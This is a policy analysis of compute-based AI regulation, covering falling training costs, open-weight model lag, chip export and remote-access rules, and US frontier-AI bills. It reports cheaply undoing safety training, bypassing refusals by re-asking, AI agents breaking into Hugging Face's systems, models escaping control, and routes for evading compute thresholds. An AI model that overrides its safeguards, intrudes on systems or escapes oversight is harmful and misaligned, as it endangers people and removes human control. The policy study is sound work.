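Ho and colleagues' 2025 ability score predicts most benchmark results fairly well, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse on one that relies on images. Developers can push one skill ahead of the others through their choice of training data. A developer that wanted only a biology model could probably build it with less compute than a general score suggests, as AlphaFold 2 shows. If a developer instead removed the relevant biology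 from its training data, its model might need more compute than the general rate implies to reach the same dangerous ability.

The closest study of harmful uses, *Small models, big threats* by RAND researcher Prateek Puri (2026), collected results for more than 5,000 openly available language models on six general benchmarks. It found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Size is a guide to the hardware needed to run a model, but a weaker guide to the computing power used to train it, because a small model can train on a great deal of text or learn from a large one.

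Puri then asked how much hardware a criminal would need. He divided past campaigns, including disinformation around the Brexit vote and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars, into tasks such as writing posts, making images and cloning voices. He measured the compute that each task took on an Nvidia V100, an older chip that the United States does not restrict, and varied the assumptions in repeated simulations. Ten V100s, which would cost thousands of dollars second-hand, were enough for every campaign even at the highest estimate.

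These results are about running models that already exist. Puri also assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job. He acknowledges that nobody has fully proved this, but he cites two experiments that offer some support. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In the other, people recognized fake images from a small model only about 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

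Fraud and disinformation also differ from the harms that compute rules mainly target. If small models can already be used for them, regulators have no large training run left to watch, whatever the value of g. For help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, getting the missing evidence would take a study built like MIRI's. Researchers would choose a test of the dangerous ability and a passing score, give the test to models from successive years whose training compute is known, and record which passing model used the least training compute each year. They would need to include specialized and distilled models, which a study of general benchmarks can more easily leave out.

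## Whether cheaper training defeats the rules

Falling costs make it easier to evade rules that cover only the largest clusters. A developer that can train a dangerous model on 750 H100s does not need a billion-dollar chip order or a 50-megawatt grid connection, so a regulator might never notice it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that oversight of the largest developers stays useful anyway, because those developers encounter each new danger first, which gives everyone else time to prepare. Barnett argues that governments could permanently lose control without noticing. Both sides accept that the cost of any given ability keeps falling. They disagree about how long the delay lasts, what defenders can do with it, and whether an old danger matters less once the leaders have better models.

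### Why the largest developers meet new dangers first

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of such a fall. Someone with $5 can now build the old program, which they call the access effect. Someone who still spends $1,000 can build a better one, which they call the performance effect. They write a model's performance as

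p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a.

Suppose a model gains some dangerous ability once its performance passes a certain level. A leading developer reaches that level first, a mid-sized company later, and an individual later still. By the time the mid-sized company reaches it, the leading developer has a stronger model.

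This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns new methods at once, and that people use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Leaders' budgets have grown quickly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders also keep many of their methods secret, which widens their lead. But a leader that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, lets everyone use its abilities at once. The lead also shrinks on tasks where a better model is no more useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget would improve them very little.

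Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users. A government that oversees the largest clusters can learn of the danger early in that period. It can then have developers use their stronger models to find and repair software flaws, or it can restrict the laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA needed to make a pathogen.

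They concede that this may fail if a model lets individuals cause enormous harm, or if nobody can control models above some level of performance. They also note that leaders could lose some of their advantage by putting safety ahead of new abilities. Conditional access would have this effect if it slowed the leaders but not their followers.

### How governments could lose control

Barnett defines danger more broadly. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help someone build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that automates AI research would qualify even if it contained no information about weapons.

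Regulators could lose control gradually. As methods improve, a developer can train a dangerous model with less compute than the legal threshold, so regulators have to lower the threshold. Later the developer needs so few chips that nobody monitors a cluster of that size. Barnett thinks rules based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

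Governments could also lose control as soon as one developer trains a dangerous model. They would then have to watch the few chips needed to run a model as well as the thousands needed to train one. Barnett rates both the release of a dangerous model and the progress of algorithms as almost impossible to reverse.

He expects no clear warning before the point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, or how to measure whether a model could drive AI research on its own. He concludes that governments should act early. That is a good argument for cheap preparations such as a chip register, which would be useful under either paper's assumptions. It is weaker support for expensive measures, because a government that can't tell how close that point is might pay for them decades too soon.

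Much of the disagreement is about whether a danger is relative, meaning that it shrinks when others have better models, or absolute. A trading program that beats every rival loses its value when someone builds a better one, so its danger is relative. Hacking is partly relative, because a defender with a stronger model can find a flaw before the attacker does. A recipe for a pathogen is just as deadly however capable the leading models are, so its danger is absolute. Pilz and colleagues accept this, and say that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A model that escapes human control would also be an absolute danger, and Barnett puts far more weight on that case than they do.

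### How long the delay lasts

A criminal is more likely to download a model than to train one. The most relevant delay for misuse is therefore the time it takes for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to match the best closed model, which people can use only through its developer.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail the leading models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it compared the best open-weight model available with earlier leading models and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average delay was four months. When the open model had to score higher than the leading model, the delay was six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

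The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It gave each model up to five attempts at 70 short tasks, and also had the models try a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had found a delay of six to ten months.

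AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. An early sign came in August, when the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat newer closed models on a test of finding known flaws but trailed them on a test of exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on a broader index of hacking ability, which is better evidence than either test alone.

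The figures Epoch AI collected also show how little compute the followers use. The last column of the table gives the number of H100s needed to supply each total in 90 days, at the useful rate assumed earlier.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch AI's index | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147.4 | 161,000 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 21,000 |
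| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | 1,400 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | 1,900 |

Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for the two closed models speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap. But even if the estimate for GPT-5 is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and far below Belfield's 10^26. Developers of newer open models may have used much more compute, but a company could train a model close to the best of the previous summer without crossing either threshold.

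Small clusters are therefore a slower route to dangerous abilities than open release. At the efficiency rates given earlier, a developer with 750 H100s would need between one and 5.4 years to reproduce an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP. A criminal relying on open releases would wait only four to seven months, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year. The time defenders have depends mostly on whether a few companies publish their weights.

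### What defenders have done with the delay

Hacking is the first real test of the critical period. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 200 vetted organizations before releasing a similar model to the public. By late May 2026, those organizations had used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws that notable organizations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced the model.

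Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix, and attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before they reached users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could build attacks from recent Firefox and Windows fixes. Defenders who use the delay to publish thousands of fixes therefore also need to get them to users faster.

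People who work with open models disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, which hosts open models and used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

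The evidence so far supports Pilz and colleagues on software, where defenders with early access found many flaws. But they had early access because Anthropic chose to give it, and software is the easiest case because a company can send a repair to millions of machines. The fastest vaccine development on record, for Covid-19, took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorization. A delay of four to seven months would be too short even for that, and defenders would first have to know which pathogen to expect.

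### Training over the internet

Distributed training spreads a run over several sites, so the chips have to send their corrections to the model over much slower links. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full set of corrections at 16 bits each is 144 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes to send over a 1-gigabit line. Sending one after each of 10,000 steps would take 133 days. If each site instead trains its own copy for 100 steps and sends only the combined change, the transfers take 32 hours in total. The copies become different between transfers, so developers have to limit the resulting loss of quality.

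Barnett cites Covenant-72B, a model of this size that a group trained over the internet in 2026 with participants who didn't have to trust one another. By the formula given earlier, each trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training would have taken 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The run would have crossed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP after 2.3 trillion tokens and the EU's threshold after 23 trillion. Commercial developers have probably done larger distributed runs, since Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 across the data centers of at least two cloud providers.

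Distributed training is a much bigger problem for the treaty than for Belfield's scheme. If distributing the training caused no loss of efficiency, 20 unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The chips would cost about $10 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2,000 such clusters, so a developer trying to evade Belfield's rules would more likely use ten data centers with 3,200 chips each, which regulators could find if the countries involved shared their records.

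### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation lets a developer copy part of a leading lab's progress with very little compute. Collecting 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each from a closed model would cost $250,000, at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. Training an existing 72-billion-parameter open model once on those answers would take about 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or eight days on 16 H100s. This compute is below even the treaty's reporting limit of 10^22 FLOP.

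Chip rules can do little about such a small run, but the owner of the stronger model can do more. It can check who its customers are, watch for accounts that request answers in bulk, or keep the model private, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. Regulators could make such checks a condition of the owner's access to chips, but once the owner publishes the model's weights, anyone can train another model on its answers without the owner's knowledge.

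A user can undo a model's safety training even more cheaply. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, were enough. AISI got past most of DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals to help with hacking tasks by asking again. A developer that received chips for making a model refuse dangerous requests can't ensure that the model will keep refusing them after the weights are published.

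### Spending more on each answer

Barnett worries that a model that is safe in ordinary use could become dangerous if a user lets it run for longer. But he adds that if this takes a lot of compute, only owners of large clusters that regulators already watch could do it.

AISI's tests on a simulated network give some evidence. AISI measured how far each model got as it used more tokens, up to 100 million per run. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's stronger Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so extra computing didn't make up for whatever GLM-5.2 lacked. AISI can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

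A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the cheapest model for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts would help against many poorly defended targets, but less against a single target that is beyond the model's ability. Pilz and colleagues point out that defenders can spend more on inference too, and the largest developers can run far more copies of a model than any criminal.

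### What the remedies would cost

Regulators could respond to cheaper training by changing the threshold, watching smaller clusters, limiting memory, or restricting research. They could also try to lengthen the delay by keeping dangerous weights from being published.

| Remedy | Main cost | How a developer could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the fixed threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | About twice as many models to examine | Train with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5 |
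| Set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run | The threshold rises even if older models are dangerous | Wait until the threshold has risen |
| Watch clusters of 750 or even 16 H100s | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of possible sites | Split the run among smaller clusters |
| Limit memory in unmonitored clusters | Firms can't run the largest open models on their own machines | Train a small model on more data |
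| Restrict research | Lost benefits and surveillance of researchers | Move abroad, join a secret state program, or use AI researchers |
| Restrict the release of weights | Less private hosting and independent research | Release from a country without the rule |

Enforcing a lower threshold costs more every year because more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that the number of models above any fixed threshold grows at an accelerating rate, and its forecast for 2028 has about twice as many above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest model's compute would cover a steady 15 or so models a year, and one set at a third would cover about 7, though both forecasts have wide margins of error.

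The choice between these thresholds depends on whether a model's danger comes from its abilities relative to other models or from its abilities alone. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in the largest model of its day, the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, and the compute needed for the ability falls threefold a year. A threshold that stays at a tenth of the largest run would stop covering new models with that ability after 11 months, while one fixed at a tenth of the original run would stop covering them after 2.1 years. A regulator who agrees with Pilz and colleagues might accept the moving threshold, since it follows the newest dangers, but a regulator who agrees with Barnett would have to keep lowering a fixed threshold. That might be unpopular, given that Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

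Monitoring smaller clusters requires finding far more of them. The chips not held by the five largest owners, about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, would fill some 6,100 clusters of 750 or 290,000 clusters of 16. A cluster of 16 draws only about 23 kilowatts before cooling, too little to stand out from an ordinary commercial building. Barnett suggests that small buyers rent time on cloud computers instead of buying chips, which would leave most chips in a few large data centers that inspectors can visit. Gomes objects that restrictions make poorer countries more dependent on foreign providers. Barnett's plan would be easier to accept if those countries could choose among several providers.

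Limits on memory target distributed training directly, because each site usually holds a full copy of the model. A common training setup stores 16 bytes for every parameter, so sixteen H100s, with 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, can hold about 80 billion parameters, just enough for Covenant-72B. Halving the memory would limit each site to about 40 billion. But Epoch AI reports that training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1× a year since 2022, so developers are already putting much more compute into models of a given size. The limit would also stop firms from running the largest open models, whose weights take up about a terabyte, on their own unmonitored machines. Barnett might count that as a benefit, since it would keep a dangerous model of that size off those machines.

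Research restrictions aim to slow the fall in training costs, and Barnett thinks governments would need some to restrain AI for more than a few months. Few people can advance the leading methods, so a government would struggle to recruit them in secret. But states that won't let inspectors into military data centers may not let them into classified research programs either. If AI systems can do the research, inspectors will learn much less from interviewing human researchers.

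Restricting the release of weights would do the most to lengthen the delay defenders have now, and Pilz and colleagues recommend giving the weights of advanced models only to trusted researchers. Under such restrictions, according to AISI, users would lose the ability to host a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it, rely on a version that nobody can withdraw, and do some kinds of safety research. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, but two weeks adds little to a delay of several months.

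A government could make chip access depend on such restrictions. But the leading open models in AISI's and Epoch AI's comparisons come from Chinese companies, which American rules already bar from buying Nvidia's newest chips. To influence when these companies publish their models, Washington would have to offer them chips or persuade Beijing to set the condition itself.

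## What governments have demanded so far in exchange for chips

Several times since the start of 2025, the United States has set terms for selling AI chips abroad. It has asked buyers to guard against theft and smuggling and to invest in American data centers, and in one case it claimed a share of the seller's proceeds. It has not asked buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

### Terms of sale from 2025 to early 2026

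The Biden administration came closest to conditional access in its last week with the AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025. The rule would have required a license to export advanced AI chips to most of the world and capped how many most countries could import. Data center operators could avoid the caps by joining the Data Center Validated End-User program, a list of approved companies. To qualify, they had to meet US government standards for physical and computer security, report regularly on their chips, and accept limits on where they built. An American company with the broadest approval could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside a group of close allies.

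The program overlapped with Belfield's proposal, which includes a duty to protect against theft. The rule also put export controls on the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but neither measure required anyone to test a model.

No operator ever had to comply with the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule. Belfield's export agreement would require more of many of the same governments.

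That month President Trump visited the Gulf and began to negotiate country by country. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) would get large numbers of American chips for a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the White House said, the UAE would invest in American data centers at least as large as its own and tighten its rules against diverting American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Under the export rules' measure of computing power, each allotment equals about 119,000 H100s, nearly four times the cluster in the 90-day example.

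In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse certain chip sales to China and introduced case-by-case review. The change carried out President Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200. Sellers had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones, and buyers needed procedures to prevent barred users from accessing the chips. Trump also said the government would take 25% of the proceeds.

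By May 11, 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If each chip matched an H200, they would fill 27 clusters of 32,000 chips. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. American regulators have few other ways to influence Tencent or Alibaba, so licensing gave them a rare chance to ask for safety tests. But Beijing was already discouraging the purchases, and more conditions would probably have made them even less attractive.

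A draft reported in March 2026 would have applied the Gulf approach more widely. Foreign governments whose companies wanted about 200,000 chips or more might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees, and American officials could have inspected the sites. The department did not adopt it.

Safety tests stayed off these lists because the exporting country benefits directly from investment and protection against diversion, while the benefit of a safer foreign model is spread over everyone. If the buyer refuses a safety condition, the seller alone loses the order.

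### The limit on renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, these rules dealt mainly with where chips went and left open who could use them remotely. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Moonshot, for example, reportedly used servers in Thailand. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell.

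The Commerce Department responded with "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on November 19, before the public had commented. Companies can comment until mid-January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to ensure that nobody can get around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, not the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues want to ban.

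Under the rule, an exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center outside the United States that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. The same limit applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

A chip's TPP is its rated speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 that is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so a data center passes the limit with its 758th H100. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s would also pass it, as would four racks of the newer GB300 system. Because the limit is set in computing power instead of number of chips, it doesn't loosen when chips get faster.

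At the useful rate assumed earlier, 758 H100s running for a year would perform just under 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. They would need more than seven months to match the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Moonshot reportedly explored European deals for groups of 8,000 or more Blackwell processors, which would be at least 24 times the limit if the processors matched the B200. The limit would therefore make it hard for a company to keep up with the leaders, but a developer willing to wait could still train a model close to the best of the previous summer.

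Chips rented to all of a data center's Chinese customers count together, and so do chips at "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites networked to operate as one pool. A company that rents 700 H100s to Chinese customers at each of five linked sites provides 3,500 and needs a license. The rule is less clear when a developer rents from five unrelated companies and connects the sites with its own software, because the definition better fits a network run by one operator.

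An older control, from October 2023, covers some smaller data centers. It requires a license to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and the department now says this includes a Chinese company that rents more than half of a data center's computing power. If a site with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a Chinese company, it provides that company with only 9.5 million TPP, but this is 60% of the site's computing power, so the older control applies.

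### What sellers and data centers have to check

A safety regulator could most easily copy the rule's customer checks. A seller must obtain the data center's know-your-customer records, which must cover whether persons in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data center refuses or can't supply enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

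The checks extend to intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight, a license may also be necessary when a data center's non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle data centers to the information they now need from their customers.

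A data center operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator that starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies needs a license even for chips it installed long before. Operators already above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Computing power that runs only commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate content.

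The rule also requires a license for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use the chips. The department considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries and can add others to the list. Shipments to recipients with an American parent company are exempt, but the suppliers must report to the department every month. The UAE has a separate license requirement, and Holland & Knight says the exception to it covers only transactions in which every party is on a preapproved list. The Gulf deals therefore left the UAE with access for named companies, while an American company building in Malaysia has access because it is American.

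A server maker needs a license to sell 4,000 H100s to a Malaysian company because of the destination. If the buyer had an American parent, the server maker would file monthly reports instead, but it would still have to find out who rents the chips. If a Chinese company's subsidiary will rent 1,000 of them, which total 15.8 million TPP, the sale needs a license under the new limit. If the data center signs that customer two years later, the data center itself has to apply for the license.

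Chip factories also need a license to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer lacks approved or authorized status. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized, so those without approval face immediate disruption. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and a lower export status among the consequences that the department may consider for governments that tolerate evasion.

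Under the data center limit, a customer's location determines whether a license is needed, and officials decide on applications case by case. A Chinese developer that has outsiders test every model faces the same limit as one that does no testing. A French or Indian developer can rent as many chips as it can pay for, even if it tests none of its models.

Still, the rule already connects a seller, a provider and the provider's customer as Heim and colleagues wanted, with the next shipment of chips as leverage. A safety version could keep the TPP limit and the duty to check, but replace the check on headquarters with a check on whether the developer has filed its test results. Doing that properly would take an agency able to judge the results, which the export bureau was never set up to do.

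### Whether the department has the authority

The bureau used to say that renting out computing power was outside its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its guidance that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). The bureau reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. That bill has not become law.

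The new rule tries to get around the problem by regulating the chip. An exporter breaks the law by sending a chip to a data center for a barred use, and an operator that changes the use of an installed chip has made a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chip doesn't move. For future sales, this looks like an ordinary control on how buyers use exported goods. That description fits much less well for a data center in Johor that bought its chips legally and only changed its customer list. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition existing data centers would be violating when they apply for their 90-day licenses.

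The department says that the 2023 control always covered Chinese companies that were a data center's main remote users, and it urges companies that read the control more narrowly to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls such claims about earlier deals "contestable". Many companies probably relied on the earlier guidance, and a court might well take that into account.

If courts decide that export law covers goods but not rentals, the United States would need a new statute to make a foreign cloud provider turn away a developer that skipped its safety tests. If the rule survives, officials could try something similar for foreign developers without waiting for Congress, but they would have to defend it on national security or foreign policy grounds.

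### Why export law misses developers in the United States

Export law applies when something leaves the country or changes hands abroad. National Law Review notes that chips installed in an American data center have not been exported, and that the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. As written, the November rule therefore doesn't restrict a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, although renting the same chips in Malaysia may require a license.

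The gap is much wider for safety purposes. A developer that buys 32,000 H100s for a site in Texas needs no export license, so officials have no license to attach a condition to. About 75% of the AI supercomputer capacity that Pilz and colleagues counted is in the United States. Most of the companies that Belfield's scheme is meant to supervise could train there without dealing with the export bureau. If they build in Malaysia or Brazil, they are exempt from the destination license because their parent companies are American. President Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centers abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but it is unclear what policy might follow.

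Officials have used export law against an American developer's models. Anthropic says export restrictions made it halt access to two models on June 12, 2026, and that it restored access on July 1, the day after the restrictions ended (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) identifies the models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and describes the episode as a standoff that affected AI politics around the world.

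That intervention was faster and harsher than any chip rule discussed here, and it worked on a company whose chips the government doesn't control. But it came after the models existed and applied only to them, so it gave the government no say over what Anthropic trained next.

Making access to AI chips conditional within the United States would require an act of Congress. The act would have to let an agency restrict domestic sales and rentals of the chips, say which developers qualify, and give a developer that loses access a quick appeal. It would also have to cover companies' use of chips they make for themselves. Google neither buys nor rents its TPUs, so a law covering only sales and rentals would exclude them.

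### Bills on frontier models

Congress is considering several bills on dangerous AI models, and most would let the government stop such a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. The table also includes other proposals, among them a draft by Anthropic and an older Senate bill.

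| Proposal | Whom it covers | What the government could block | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Development, deployment or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Part of the coverage test in its sponsors' earlier draft |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers | Release of an unacceptably dangerous model | A possible limit on "inputs" to development |
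| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Any release without approval | Approval applies to models, not chips |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of the most powerful systems | Continued operation after certain catastrophic incidents | Orders apply to AI systems, not chips |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models with high AI revenue or research spending | Release or use, by order of a federal judge | Model size helps decide who is covered |
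| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Release before government testing | Decides who is covered |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes an emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began together. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's work on a model, including use inside the company, after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A government that can stop development has less need to take away chips, if the developer obeys and the government knows about the model.

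Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) covers an earlier draft by the same two sponsors. That draft put its main duties on companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue and develop models using more than 10^26 operations, nearly the same tests as in California and New York. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined her. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

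Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The bill resembles the strict phase of Belfield's scheme, except that the government would withhold approval to release a model instead of access to chips. Independent organizations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

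The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, could use them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model's release. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a separate proposal.)

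One clause comes closer to limiting compute than anything in the other two bills. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs to the development". Compute is the easiest input to measure, so the office might, for example, forbid a company from using more than twice the compute of its previous largest run. On-site evaluators could check the total. This would cap training one company at a time, without requiring control over chip sales.

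Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would be eight times as big by the time the office could set its first limits.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would apply later still. It would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. This would help against a model running on its developer's servers but would do little about copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines.

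### Anthropic's draft and the risk of shutting out other tools

Anthropic's draft bill would set the highest bar for intervention. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind it covers companies with very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a rich developer with no product, which the California and New York revenue tests do not.

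The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of extreme harm, which the draft defines as more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts says that no incident the leading companies have recently disclosed caused harm on that scale, but the test concerns future risk, so a model could be blocked even if it had never caused such harm.

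According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposed bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's bill could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The June restrictions support his argument, since officials stopped two of Anthropic's own models without going to a judge. They also show why a developer would want clear limits on the power to block models, and readers who worry about political misuse may find a judge's involvement reassuring.

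The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. If a court treated the loss of chips as a suspension of development, this provision could prevent another agency from enforcing safety rules through chip access. People drafting a bill about models are unlikely to intend this, but lawmakers who want agencies to be able to use chip access for enforcement should check the wording.

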